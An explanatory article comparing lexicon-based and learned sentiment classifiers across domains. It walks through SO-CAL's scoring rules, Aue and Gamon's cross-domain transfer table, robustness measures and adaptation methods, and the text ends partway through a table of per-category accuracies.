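# Symbolic and Learned Sentiment Classifiers: How Well Each Works on New Domains and Datasets

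## The two kinds of sentiment classifier and how transfer is measured

Sentiment analysis is the part of natural language processing that deals with extracting opinions from text. Its most common task is polarity classification, which means deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion of its subject. Companies use polarity classifiers on product reviews, and political analysts use them on social media posts.

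The two main kinds of sentiment classifier are symbolic and learned. A symbolic system scores a text using a lexicon and hand-written rules. The lexicon lists words with their polarity and often their strength. The rules handle valence shifters, which are words such as "not" or "very" that change the sentiment of nearby words. The literature also calls these systems lexicon-based, rule-based or knowledge-based. A learned classifier is a model whose weights a training program fits to texts with known sentiment labels.

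Researchers have long claimed that symbolic systems keep their accuracy better than learned ones when the type of text changes. Taboada (2016), in *Sentiment Analysis*, an overview written for linguists, points out that moving a learned model to a new kind of text typically requires new training data, which means a lot of hand labelling. A lexicon that worked on every kind of text would not need this labelling.

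### One film review and one kettle

A simple symbolic classifier might have a lexicon of only five words, with the values Taboada lists for SO-CAL, a well-known symbolic system: "excellent" and "masterpiece" at +5, "good" at +3, "bad" at −3 and "terrible" at −5. The classifier adds up the values of the words it finds in a text. The sum is the text's semantic orientation (SO), which gives its polarity and strength. The classifier labels the text positive if the SO is above zero and negative if it is below zero, and makes no decision at zero.

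The learned classifier in this example is linear, meaning that it has one weight per word and also adds the weights up. Suppose that training on labelled film reviews gave weights of −0.9 to "mess", −0.8 to "bad", −0.5 to "2", −0.4 to "plot" and −0.3 to "script", and about zero to every other word below. These numbers are invented, but *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011) describes a classifier trained on film reviews in which "plot", "script" and "2" all counted against a film, the last because sequels tend to get worse reviews.

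An invented film review reads, "The plot is a mess and the script is bad." Of its words, only "bad" is in the lexicon, so the SO is −3. The linear classifier gives −0.4 − 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.8 = −2.4. Both correctly classify the review as negative, but the linear classifier uses more of its words. If the review ended after "mess", the linear classifier would still be right, while the lexicon would give zero.

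Then a customer reviews a kettle: "Boils 2 litres in a minute and has never leaked. Not bad." The customer is happy, but the lexicon scores the review −3 and the linear classifier scores it −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3, so both wrongly label it negative.

Each error needs a different fix. The five-word system has no rule for negation. SO-CAL has one that moves the value of a negated word four points towards the opposite polarity, so "not bad" scores −3 + 4 = +1 and SO-CAL classifies the review as positive. Once written, the rule applies to every word in the lexicon, and to reviews of kettles as much as films. The rule doesn't help if the customer leaves out "Not bad", because the rest of the praise is in "never leaked" and "in a minute", and the lexicon contains none of those words. A longer lexicon would fix that by raising coverage, the share of texts in which a lexicon finds at least one of its words.

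The learned classifier could give the phrase "not bad" its own weight if enough film reviewers had used it. Even if that weight were +1.0, the kettle review would still score −0.3 because of the weight on "2". The weight on "2" was sensible for films, and nothing in the film reviews could have shown that it would be noise in a kettle review. Correcting it takes labelled kettle reviews or some other information about kettles.

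### How a learned classifier gets its weights

The units that carry weights are called features, and in the older classifiers they are mostly n-grams, which are runs of n adjacent words. "Bad" is a unigram and "not bad" is a bigram. A program turns each text into a long row of numbers, one per n-gram, recording how often the n-gram occurs or only whether it occurs. As Taboada and colleagues point out, such a classifier treats "good" and "not good" as unrelated features, so the training texts have to contain enough examples of each.

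Naive Bayes is the simplest way to set the weights. It estimates how frequent each n-gram is in positive and in negative training texts, and treats the n-grams as independent of each other once the class is known. The score of a text is then

log [P(positive) / P(negative)] + Σ nᵢ · log [P(fᵢ | positive) / P(fᵢ | negative)],

where nᵢ is the number of times n-gram fᵢ occurs in the text. If "mess" is six times as frequent in negative reviews as in positive ones, each "mess" adds log(1/6), or about −1.8. The independence assumption is plainly false of real language, and the method works surprisingly well anyway.

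A support vector machine (SVM) treats each text as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. It is trained to find the boundary that separates positive from negative texts with the widest margin, and a new text gets the label of the side it falls on. A basic SVM is a linear classifier, like the one in the kettle example, but training sets all the weights together instead of one at a time.

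In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan tested naive Bayes and an SVM on 1,400 film reviews, half of them positive. With the presence or absence of 16,165 unigrams as features, naive Bayes reached 81.0% accuracy and the SVM 82.9%. These are in-domain figures, since the classifiers were trained and tested on reviews from the same collection.

They also tried something close to the five-word lexicon. Two computer science graduate students each listed words that ought to signal a good or bad film, and a program counted them in each review. One list had ten words, scored 58% and tied on 75% of the reviews. The other had seventeen words, scored 64% and tied on 39%. The ties were mostly reviews that contained none of the listed words. A third list of fourteen words, chosen after looking at word frequencies in the reviews (test reviews included), scored 69% and tied on only 16%. It contained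 "still" and the question mark, which few people would think of unprompted. So length was only part of the problem, and looking at the data helped a good deal. These results are not a fair test of symbolic systems in general, since by Taboada's count English sentiment lexicons range from about 5,000 words to nearly 76,000.

### What counts as a domain

The kettle review comes from a different domain than the film reviews. Researchers often use the word "domain" but have never agreed on what it means. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, calls it an overloaded term that usually refers to texts with a common topic or genre but can also cover style, medium and the writers' demographics.

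*Can Humans Identify Domains?* (Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2024) found that people can often recognise such categories from the text alone, although the boundaries are blurry. Twelve annotators sorted about 9,100 English sentences into eleven genres, with three annotators on each sentence. Their agreement was 0.53 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.66 when they saw five sentences at a time. The majority vote matched the true source for 68% of single sentences and 81% of the longer passages. Textbooks, biographies and academic articles were hard to tell apart even with the extra context.

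A workable definition of a domain is a type of text that differs from others in topic, genre, length, source or period. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) defines a domain more formally as a joint probability distribution over texts and their labels, and a domain shift as any difference between two such distributions. Its six sentiment domains are appliances, beauty products, books, games, software and airlines.

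Under a literal reading of the formal definition, almost every new dataset is a new domain, because no two collections have exactly the same distribution. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) adopts a view from an earlier paper by Plank that is more useful here. In this view, a corpus is a sample from one region of a large "variety space", whose dimensions include properties of the language and the annotation. A new dataset in the same domain is another sample from roughly the same region. It contains the same type of text, but somebody else collected it, perhaps with a different rule for turning star ratings into labels. A dataset from a new domain is a sample from a different region.

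Real pairs of datasets rarely differ in only one way. Vilares, Gómez-Rodríguez and Alonso (2016), in *Universal, Unsupervised (Rule-Based), Uncovered Sentiment Analysis*, use one corpus of single sentences from film reviews and another of long film reviews. They describe the two as the same domain because both are about films, but the texts differ greatly in length. A classifier that does well on the sentences and badly on the long reviews may have trouble with long texts rather than with new datasets in general.

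### Three things "robust" can mean

In papers, "robust" can refer to any of three separate properties of a classifier: high accuracy on new text, a small drop in accuracy when it moves to a new domain or dataset, or similar accuracy across domains and datasets.

The simplest measure of transfer is level, the accuracy on text from outside the training domain. It also matters most to a user with unlabelled kettle reviews to classify.

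The loss from moving to a new domain is harder to measure, because it depends on which scores are compared. Calderon and colleagues distinguish two measures. The source drop compares a model's score on the new domain with its score on the domain it trained on. The target drop compares its score on the new domain with that of a model trained there. In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so the source drop is 15 points each time. If the same kind of model scores 80 on B when trained on B, the target drop for B is 5 points. If it scores 70 on C when trained on C, the model from A does 5 points better than the one trained on C, and the source drop reflects the difficulty of C. The two drops differ by the difference between the two in-domain scores. In their experiments, which covered over 14,000 shifts, a harder target domain often explained a large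 source drop.

The term "transfer drop" is best kept for in-domain accuracy minus out-of-domain accuracy on the same test set. Measuring it requires enough labelled data in the target domain to train a second model, which people usually lack, so many papers report the source drop instead. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) measures robustness by a "generalization gap", the absolute difference between a model's scores on its source and target domains. On tweets the gap was 0.271 for RoBERTa and 0.240 for BERT, two neural networks pretrained on large amounts of text, although RoBERTa scored higher in-domain. A gap like this combines the effect of changing domains with the difficulty of tweets, and it can widen simply because the in-domain score rose.

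Spread is the difference between a system's best and worst accuracy across several domains. Calderon and colleagues note a related usage in which "robustness" means low variance.

The invented figures below show how much the three can differ. Classifiers A and B train on film reviews. Each figure in brackets is the score the classifier would get if it trained on the target domain instead.

| System | Kitchen | Hotels | Phones | Level (mean) | Mean transfer drop | Spread |
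|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 78 (90) | 80 (91) | 76 (89) | 78 | 12 | 4 |
| Classifier B | 64 (68) | 80 (84) | 72 (76) | 72 | 4 | 16 |
| General lexicon | 70 | 71 | 69 | 70 | undefined | 2 |

Classifier A has the highest level, B has a smaller transfer drop than A, and the lexicon has the smallest spread, so any of the three can accurately be called the most robust, depending on the measure. For most purposes A is the best choice, even though it has the largest transfer drop.

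Nobody fitted the lexicon to labelled film reviews or any other training domain, so it has no in-domain accuracy from which to calculate a transfer drop. The claim that "the lexicon loses less than the classifier when the domain changes" therefore has no exact meaning. A comparison between the two kinds of system has to use the level of their accuracy and its spread across domains.

A lexicon has no training domain, but its builders may still have drawn on particular kinds of text. Taboada and colleagues took many of SO-CAL's words from 400 consumer reviews and 100 film reviews, along with an older general dictionary, and then gave each word a value by hand. Testing SO-CAL on more reviews is therefore less demanding than testing it on, say, medical notes.

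Spread and transfer drop also share a weakness, because a useless system can score perfectly on both. A program that always answers "positive" scores 50% on every balanced test set, so its spread and transfer drop are both zero. Accuracy should therefore be compared with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, which varies with the data. The collection from which Pang and colleagues drew their film reviews had 1,301 positive and 752 negative reviews, so always guessing "positive" would have scored 63% on it, about the same as the better of the two students' word lists scored on the balanced sample.

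### The claim and the studies behind it

In *How Important is Syntactic Parsing Accuracy?*, Gómez-Rodríguez, Alonso-Alonso and Vilares (2017) make the typical claim that symbolic systems "perform robustly across different datasets and domains". They say they cannot guarantee this for many machine learning models, which "do not generalize so well". They mention this in passing as one of three reasons for choosing a symbolic system, and the paper, which is about parsing accuracy, doesn't test it. The first quotation sounds like a claim about level or spread, and the second more like one about transfer drop. Taboada's overview likewise describes lexicon-based methods as robust across domains without any change to the dictionaries. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, a May 2026 survey by De, Gosai and colleagues, still lists domain drift among the open challenges of sentiment analysis.

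Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues cite three studies for the claim, and these are the usual ones.

- Aue and Gamon (2005), in *Customizing Sentiment Classifiers to New Domains*, moved learned classifiers between four domains and compared four ways of adapting them with little labelled data, without testing a symbolic system.
- Taboada and colleagues ran SO-CAL over several collections of text, without running a learned classifier of their own beside it.
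- Vilares and colleagues, whose paper the later literature dates to 2017, ran a symbolic system with syntactic rules and a neural network trained on film-review sentences over the same three English corpora, which makes theirs the only direct comparison of the three.

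## Learned classifiers outside their training domain: Aue and Gamon's experiment

A sentiment classifier has to be customisable to new domains to be useful, but many domains have little labelled text. Aue and Gamon, who worked at Microsoft, first measured how much performance dropped when a classifier was applied to a new domain, then tried to reduce that drop.

### Four domains and one kind of classifier

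They used four collections of English text:

- 2,000 film reviews, from a later version of the collection that Pang and colleagues built
- 2,000 book reviews
- 12,320 short comments from a survey about Microsoft's Knowledge Base, an online library of support articles (called "kb" below)
- 4,935 short comments from a survey about Microsoft's Product Support Services ("pss")

Each collection is about half positive, so the majority baseline is between 50% and 52%.

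Sentiment is much harder to identify in the survey comments than in the reviews. Gamon's *Sentiment classification on customer feedback data* (2004) had already used similar comments from Microsoft surveys, which averaged between two and three sentences. Customers also gave a satisfaction score from 1 to 4, which Gamon used as the label so that the comments did not have to be labelled by hand. A human evaluator read 200 random comments and found only 117 clearly positive or negative. Another 50 expressed no sentiment, 16 were balanced and 17 were too incoherent to classify. All 200 still had a score, so no reader could have inferred some of the labels from the text.

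This limits the accuracy a classifier can reach. Gamon's best classifier separated comments scored 1 from comments scored 4 with 77.5% accuracy. On the 117 comments that the human could classify, its accuracy was 85.5%, but always guessing "negative" would have been right for 77.8% of them.

For the 2005 experiment, Aue and Gamon trained support vector machines on binary n-gram features, which record only whether an n-gram occurs. There are far more n-grams than training texts, and most of them have nothing to do with sentiment, so they kept only the most predictive ones. Their measure of predictiveness was the log likelihood ratio, which compares how many texts of each class contain an n-gram with how many would contain it if the n-gram were unrelated to sentiment:

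G² = 2 Σ O · log(O / E).

The sum runs over four counts: positive texts with the n-gram, positive texts without it, negative texts with it and negative texts without it. O is the observed count and E is the expected count.

Suppose that "mess" occurs in 60 of 1,000 negative film reviews and 10 of 1,000 positive ones. If it were unrelated to sentiment, it would occur in about 35 of each. The gap between the actual and expected counts gives a G² of about 41. A word that occurred in 35 of each would have a G² of zero. The program ranks the n-grams by G² and keeps the top few thousand. In Gamon's earlier work, the best cut-off was 2,000.

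How a learned classifier ranks features depends on its training domain. The features with the largest weights in Gamon's survey classifier included "unable to", "easy to", "not find" and "no help". These phrases are good signs of whether a support article worked, but people seldom use them when writing about a novel.

### The transfer table

Aue and Gamon trained a classifier on each domain and tested it on all four. The table below gives the accuracies in per cent, with the in-domain results in bold.

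| Trained on | Tested on films | Tested on books | Tested on kb | Tested on pss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | **90.5** | 70.3 | 57.6 | 61.4 |
| Books | 72.1 | **79.4** | 59.3 | 66.6 |
| kb | 57.1 | 58.6 | **77.3** | 81.4 |
| pss | 52.2 | 55.3 | 70.5 | **83.7** |

The axes of the original table are unlabeled. The rows are probably the training domains, because then the in-domain classifier has the highest score in every column, as one would expect. If the rows were the test domains, the pss classifier would score four points higher than the kb classifier on kb comments, which is possible but less likely. The averages below are the same under either reading, but the direction of each transfer would be reversed.

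Accuracy averages 82.7% in-domain and 63.5% out-of-domain, a mean drop of about 19 points. Random guessing would score about 50%, so these classifiers lost more than half of their advantage over guessing when they moved to a new domain.

The average combines two very different situations. Classifiers averaged 73.6% accuracy when they moved between films and books or between the two surveys, but only 58.5% when they moved between reviews and surveys. Survey classifiers did worse on reviews (55.8%) than review classifiers did on surveys (61.2%). The film and book collections differ in topic but both consist of reviews, whereas reviews and survey comments also differ in length, purpose and where the labels come from. The table can't separate the effects of these differences.

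The kb classifier scored 77.3% on its own domain and 81.4% on pss, so its source drop is 77.3 − 81.4 = −4.1 points, a gain. It did better on pss because those comments were easier to classify. A classifier trained on pss scored 83.7% there, so the transfer drop is 83.7 − 81.4 = 2.3 points, a small loss. Calderon and colleagues call this the "unobserved" scenario, because somebody without labelled pss comments to train on would see only the gain.

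The distinction between source drop and transfer drop also matters for films and books, but in the other direction. The film classifier's accuracy fell from 90.5% on films to 70.3% on books, a source drop of 20 points. A classifier trained on book reviews reached only 79.4% on books, so the transfer drop was 9 points. More than half of the source drop came from book reviews being harder to classify.

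Newer models lose much less accuracy on average. Calderon and colleagues tested two large pretrained networks, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on six sentiment domains after further training on one domain at a time. The average drop in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 3.0 points for RoBERTa and 2.1 for DeBERTa, though the worst drops were 19.8 and 10.3 points. All six domains consist of product or airline reviews, so the test includes no shift like the one from long film reviews to two-sentence survey comments. The averages are therefore not directly comparable with the 19-point drop in Aue and Gamon's 2005 table. Their result is good evidence about SVMs with n-gram features but much weaker evidence about learned classifiers in general.

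### The best of 24 settings

Each figure in the transfer table is the best of 24 settings. This makes the out-of-domain figures too optimistic, because someone without labeled data from the new domain can't know which setting will do best there.

Research on image classifiers has examined this problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) distinguishes three ways of choosing a model's settings: testing them on held-out data from the training domains, leaving out one training domain at a time, and testing them on the target domain itself, which is known as oracle selection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the extra accuracy from oracle selection as possible leakage of test information. It also notes that these gains can be relatively large when there is only one test domain, because it is easier to choose settings that fit one domain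 than several at once. Every out-of-domain cell in Aue and Gamon's table has a single test domain.

A rough calculation indicates the size of the effect. An accuracy of about 60% on 2,000 test texts has a standard error of 1.1 points. If 24 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would on average be about two standard errors too high, or roughly 2 points. Real settings share most of their errors, which reduces the effect of luck. They also differ in quality, which can increase the advantage of using the test labels to choose a setting. In Gamon's earlier experiments, the choice of features alone moved peak accuracy on survey comments from 74.5% to 77.5%.

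The in-domain figures benefit from the same selection, but more legitimately, because anyone with enough labelled text to train a classifier can hold some back to choose the settings. A user who trained a classifier on one domain and applied it to another would therefore probably see a larger drop than the table shows. Since the selection biases the results against Aue and Gamon's conclusion that unadapted classifiers transfer poorly, that conclusion is safer.

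### Four ways to adapt the classifier

Before any adaptation, a user can simply choose the best source domain. For each target, the best single source gave these results:

| Target | Best source | Accuracy | Worst source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Books | 72.1 | pss | 52.2 |
| Books | Films | 70.3 | pss | 55.3 |
| kb | pss | 70.5 | Films | 57.6 |
| pss | kb | 81.4 | Films | 61.4 |

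The best sources average 73.6% and the worst 56.6%, a difference of about 17 points. Choosing the best source also cuts the mean transfer drop from 19 points to 9. The choice is obvious with these four domains, because film reviews resemble book reviews and the two surveys resemble each other, but it is harder with a longer list. *Recommendation Chart of Domains for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2020) compares eleven similarity measures for choosing the best source among twenty review domains, on the hypothesis that similar domains transfer better to each other.

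A method that uses labelled text from other domains is worth the extra work only if it outperforms a classifier trained on the best of those domains alone.

The simplest remedy is to train one classifier on all the labelled texts from the other three domains. For example, a classifier for film reviews would be trained on book reviews, kb comments and pss comments. N-grams that signal sentiment in all three should get large weights, while those specific to one domain should count for less.

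Pooling avoids the need to choose a source, but the best source can end up as a small share of the training data. If every available text went into the pool for films, the 2,000 book reviews, which were the best source, would make up only about a tenth of it. The rest would be survey comments, and classifiers trained on those scored only 52% and 57% on films.

Gamon returned to the idea eight years later with Mansour, Refaei and colleagues in *Revisiting The Old Kitchen Sink* (2013). In one experiment, they again trained on three pooled domains and tested on a fourth, but the domains were more alike: Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. The pooled classifier averaged 80.3%, compared with 83.1% for classifiers trained on the target domain. With 27 domains, 25 of them Amazon product categories, training on the other 26 gave an average of 92.0%, compared with 92.3% in-domain.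 They used only one-star and five-star reviews from Amazon, which are easier to classify than moderate ones. Some categories were also very small, and tools and hardware had only 28 labelled reviews. On tweets, the domain least like the others, the pooled classifier scored 68.5%, compared with 72.8% in-domain.

So pooling works well when some of the pool resembles the target. This is easier than finding the single best source, because the user doesn't have to know which part of the pool resembles the target. Aue and Gamon's four domains form two pairs with little in common, which is close to the worst case for pooling.

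The second remedy is also to train on the three pooled domains, but with only the n-grams that occur in a collection of unlabelled text from the target domain.

Discarding n-grams that never occur in the target text affects the classifier through training, since those n-grams would add nothing to any score there. An SVM sets all its weights together, so if "screenplay" helps to separate good films from bad ones, other words can get smaller weights. Without "screenplay", the SVM has to rely more on words that film reviewers share with the writers of the target texts. Discarding it also frees a place among the top few thousand features.

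This remedy removes features that are useless in the new domain but keeps misleading ones. For the kettle review, it would drop "script" but keep "2", because kettle reviews mention capacities in litres.

**An ensemble with a small tuned combiner.** Instead of merging the texts, the third remedy keeps a separate classifier for each source domain and combines their outputs. A small set of labelled target texts determines how much each classifier counts:

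1. Train one classifier on each of the three source domains.
2. Run all three on the small set of labelled target texts.
3. Train a second, much smaller model to predict the correct label from the three outputs.
4. Apply the three classifiers and the combiner to the remaining target texts.

A combiner with three inputs can learn from few examples because it has only a few weights to set, compared with thousands in an n-gram classifier. For pss comments, it should soon rely mainly on the kb classifier. But it can't learn anything about individual words, so if all three classifiers misclassify "never leaked", reweighting their votes won't correct the error.

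Mansour and colleagues also tested ensembles on their 27 domains. In most of them, a combiner trained on 10 labelled target texts did about as well as one trained on 100, so having few weights does seem to reduce the amount of labelled text needed. But their pooled classifier, which used no labelled target text, beat the ensemble in more domains than it lost, though the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. On the four Amazon domains the ensemble averaged 80.5%, about the same as pooling.

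**Naive Bayes with unlabelled target text.** The fourth remedy ignores the other domains. It starts with a few labelled texts from the target domain and adds a large number of unlabelled ones, using a procedure called expectation maximisation (EM):

1. Train a naive Bayes classifier on the labelled target texts.
2. Use it to estimate, for every unlabelled text, the probability that the text is positive.
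3. Train the classifier again on all the texts, counting each unlabelled one partly as positive and partly as negative, in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the estimated probability that a text of class c contains n-gram f is

P(f | c) = [1 + Σ P(c | d) · x(f, d)] / [2 + Σ P(c | d)],

where both sums run over all texts d, and x(f, d) is 1 if the text contains the n-gram and 0 if it doesn't. For a labelled text, P(c | d) is simply 1 or 0. The added 1 and 2 prevent any estimate from being exactly zero or one.

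Suppose that none of 100 labelled kettle reviews contains "leaked", so the first classifier learns nothing about the word. But 300 unlabelled reviews contain it, and many of these also contain "terrible" or "returned", so the classifier gives them an average 80% probability of being negative. In step 3 they count as 240 negative reviews and 60 positive ones. If the two classes are about equally large, each "leaked" now adds log(60/240), or about −1.4, to a review's score. In the next round, the classifier can use "leaked" to recognise negative reviews that contain none of the words it started with. "Never leaked" can acquire a positive weight in the same way.

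EM can also fail, because it divides texts into two groups by the words they use, and those groups may not be positive and negative. They could instead be, say, texts about kettles and texts about toasters. The labelled texts give EM an initial grouping by sentiment, and having more of them makes it less likely to move away from that grouping.

EM was the most successful of the four remedies. Using 100 or 200 labelled texts from the target domain along with unlabelled ones, it did better than training on labelled text alone, even when that included all the labelled text from the other domains. Unlabelled text from the target domain therefore helped more than thousands of labelled reviews from other domains. EM still needs new labels for every new domain, but 100 or 200 is far fewer than the 2,000 in the smallest of the four collections.

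### A comparison without a lexicon

The experiment included no symbolic system, so the table can't show whether a lexicon would have done better. Gamon's earlier paper gives reasons for leaving lexicons out, at least for survey comments. He thought a detailed semantic resource was unlikely to help with texts so short and incoherent. He also found that many of the most useful features, such as "of", "off" and "try the", were not terms anyone would put in a sentiment lexicon.

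Later papers have sometimes overstated the results in the table. Taboada and colleagues cite it for the statement that the accuracy of learned classifiers "drops precipitously (almost to chance)" in a different domain. This fairly describes the pss classifier's 52.2% on films, and arguably the other results from training on surveys and testing on reviews. It does not describe the average of 63.5%, still less the 70% to 81% between similar domains. Vilares and colleagues cite the same experiment for the milder statement that supervised systems "do not perform so well" when the domain changes, which the table supports.

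The table gives scores against which a symbolic system can be compared. On film reviews, the two classifiers trained on survey comments scored 52% and 57%, and the one trained on book reviews scored 72%. Both of the short word lists that students wrote for Pang and colleagues scored higher than the two survey classifiers, though on a smaller sample of film reviews. This rough comparison suggests that even a crude lexicon could compete with a classifier trained on survey comments, but one trained on book reviews would be much harder to beat.

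## One dictionary on many kinds of text: the SO-CAL evaluation

SO-CAL (Semantic Orientation CALculator) has a dictionary of about 5,000 words and rules for how nearby words change their values, whereas the lists that students wrote for Pang and colleagues had at most seventeen words and no rules. Taboada and colleagues ran SO-CAL with the same dictionary and settings on four collections of reviews and several sets of shorter texts. They describe its performance as "consistent across domains and on completely unseen data". Since a lexicon has no transfer drop, "consistent" must refer to how much performance varies between datasets.

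### How SO-CAL scores a text

SO-CAL identifies each word's part of speech, then looks the word up in one of four dictionaries, which hold 2,252 adjectives, 1,142 nouns, 903 verbs and 745 adverbs. Each entry has a whole-number value from −5 to +5. Separate dictionaries avoid some mistakes because a word like "novel" is positive as an adjective but neutral as a noun. Some entries are phrases, whose values override those of the single words in them. For example, "funny" is +2, but "act funny" is −1.

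A native English speaker chose the dictionary's values, and three other researchers reviewed them. The researchers based each value on the word's usual meaning and ignored the star ratings of the reviews that contained it. Words with several common meanings got a compromise value. For example, "inspire" is only +2 because it is praise when a teacher inspires her students but not when a film is "inspired by true events".

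SO-CAL then adjusts these values for context. Intensifiers change a value by a percentage. "Slightly" reduces it by 50% and "somewhat" by 30%, while "really" increases it by 15%, "very" by 25% and "extraordinarily" by 50%. "Very good" is therefore 3 × 1.25 = 3.75, and "really very good" is 3 × 1.25 × 1.15, or about 4.3. Capital letters, exclamation marks and a preceding "but" also strengthen a word's value.

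To find negation, SO-CAL searches backwards from a sentiment word, skipping words such as "a" and "is", until it finds a negator or meets a word that it can't skip. (Taboada and colleagues considered a full grammatical parse, the route Vilares and colleagues later took, but worried that it would be slow.) If it finds a negator, it applies the same four-point shift that gave "not bad" a score of +1 in the kettle review. "Not very good" therefore scores

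3 × 1.25 − 4 = −0.25.

The obvious alternative, flipping the sign, would score "not very good" at −3.75 and "not good" at −3, although "not very good" is the milder criticism. It would also give "not excellent" the same score as "atrocious".

Shifting by four points also produces some odd scores. "Acceptable" is +1, so "not acceptable" scores −3, much worse than "not good" at −1. Taboada and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, whether a negated positive word or a plain negative word was stronger. The shift predicted 45% of their answers and the flip 33%, so neither models how people understand negation well. The choice made little difference to SO-CAL's accuracy on reviews, which was 78.7% with the shift and 78.4% with the flip.

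SO-CAL also ignores sentiment words in clauses about things that did not happen or may not be true, which linguists call irrealis. In "This should have been a great movie", SO-CAL scores "great" as zero. The markers that trigger this rule include modal verbs such as "should", conditionals, the word "any", verbs such as "expect" and "doubt", questions and quotation marks.

SO-CAL also adds 50% to the value of every expression that is still negative after the other rules, because the reviews contain almost twice as many positive words as negative ones and a plain sum would label too many reviews positive. The nth occurrence of a word in a text counts for 1/n of its value, so three uses of "excellent" add up to 5 + 2.5 + 1.7 = 9.2 instead of 15.

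An invented camera review shows how the rules combine: "This should have been an excellent camera. The zoom is not very good and the menus are bad." Adding the dictionary scores for "excellent", "good" and "bad" gives 5 + 3 − 3 = +5, which wrongly makes the review positive. Under SO-CAL's rules, "should" reduces the score for "excellent" to zero. "Not very good" scores −0.25, which the extra weight on negative expressions changes to −0.375. The same weight changes "bad" from −3 to −4.5. The total is −4.875, so SO-CAL correctly labels the review negative.

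### Accuracy on four collections of reviews

Taboada and colleagues tested SO-CAL on these collections, each half positive and half negative:

- Epinions 1, with 400 reviews from the consumer website Epinions, 50 in each of eight categories
- Epinions 2, with 400 new reviews in the same eight categories
- 1,900 film reviews from the collection that Pang and Lee assembled
- 2,400 reviews of cameras, printers and pushchairs, called "cameras" below

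SO-CAL's developers took words from Epinions 1 and tuned most of the settings on it. They also took words from 100 film reviews, but removed those reviews from the test data, so the other three collections were new to SO-CAL. The table gives accuracy in per cent as they added rules one at a time.

| Rules in use | Epinions 1 | Epinions 2 | Films | Cameras | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 65.5 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
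| + negation | 67.8 | 67.3 | 70.1 | 67.3 | 68.4 |
| + intensifiers | 69.3 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| + irrealis | 71.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 | 71.4 | 72.7 |
| + weight on negatives | 81.5 | 78.3 | 75.1 | 78.2 | 77.3 |
| + repetition discount | 80.3 | 80.0 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 78.7 |

With every rule in use, accuracy ranges from 76.4% to 80.3%. Accuracy was almost identical on Epinions 1 and Epinions 2, which is good evidence that the tuning did not overfit to Epinions 1. A learned classifier would normally do much better on the texts used to build it than on new ones.

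The rules together added almost 13 points. Weighting negative expressions contributed the most, 4.7 points, even though it is a crude correction for the balance of positive and negative words and has little to do with grammar. The gain from each rule depends partly on the order in which the rules were added, but the ranking stayed the same when Brooke (2009) removed one rule at a time from the full system in *A Semantic Approach to Automated Text Sentiment Analysis*, a master's thesis on SO-CAL. Removing the weight on negatives lowered performance by 5.4 points, removing negation by 3.3 and removing intensifiers by 1.4.

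The camera reviews are also easier to classify than a random sample because they exclude three-star reviews. Brooke used SO-CAL to predict whether the reviewer recommended the product in 600 three-star reviews. It was right on 56.7% of them, barely better than guessing.

### Films, cameras and the weight on negative words

The weight on negatives improved accuracy by 10.5 points on Epinions 1, 7.0 on Epinions 2 and 6.9 on cameras, but by 0.1 on films, or two or three reviews out of 1,900. Film reviews contain more negative words because people who love a film may still describe its murders and villains. Brooke found that 45% of the sentiment words in film reviews were negative, compared with 35% in camera reviews.

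The same weight therefore overcorrects on film reviews and undercorrects on camera reviews. SO-CAL recognised 89% of the negative film reviews but only 63% of the positive ones. For cameras, it recognised 70% of the negative reviews and 91% of the positive ones.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, but it would matter to anyone using SO-CAL to measure opinion. Half of the reviews in each collection are positive, but these figures imply that SO-CAL would label about 37% of the film reviews and about 60% of the camera reviews positive. An analyst relying on those labels would wrongly conclude that people liked the cameras much more than the films.

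Brooke also varied the weight, where 1.5 is the usual 50% extra:

| Weight on negatives | Films | Cameras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 76.0 | 80.3 | 4.3 |
| 1.7 | 72.7 | 81.1 | 8.4 |

The difference between the two domains can be almost nothing or more than 8 points, depending on a single weight. The best weight was 1.3 for films and 1.7 for cameras, so a lexicon also has settings that suit some domains better than others. Finding these values required labelled reviews from both domains. Still, even a weight of 1.7 lost only 5 points on films, while Aue and Gamon's classifiers lost 19 points on average when they changed domain.

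Brooke then adapted SO-CAL to each domain using learned classifiers. One, trained on 50 film reviews and 50 camera and printer reviews, predicted the type of each review so that SO-CAL could use the appropriate weight. Another identified paragraphs that only described a film, and SO-CAL gave these less weight. Accuracy rose from 76.0% to 79.1% on film reviews and from 80.3% to 81.1% on camera reviews. On Epinions 1, it stayed at about 80%, evidently because two sets of settings were too few for eight kinds of product. Accuracy on book reviews rose from 72% to 80%, but on computer reviews it fell from 94% to 86%.

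### Eight kinds of product

The Epinions collections average about 80%, but results vary widely between categories. Each percentage below comes from 50 reviews, and the last column combines the two collections.

| Category | Epinions 1 | Epinions 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| Cars | 90 | 78 | 84 |
| Music | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Phones | 80 | 84 | 82 |
| Films | 84 | 78 | 81 |
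| Hotels | 72 | 76 | 74 |
| Books | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Cookware | 68 | 78 | 73 |

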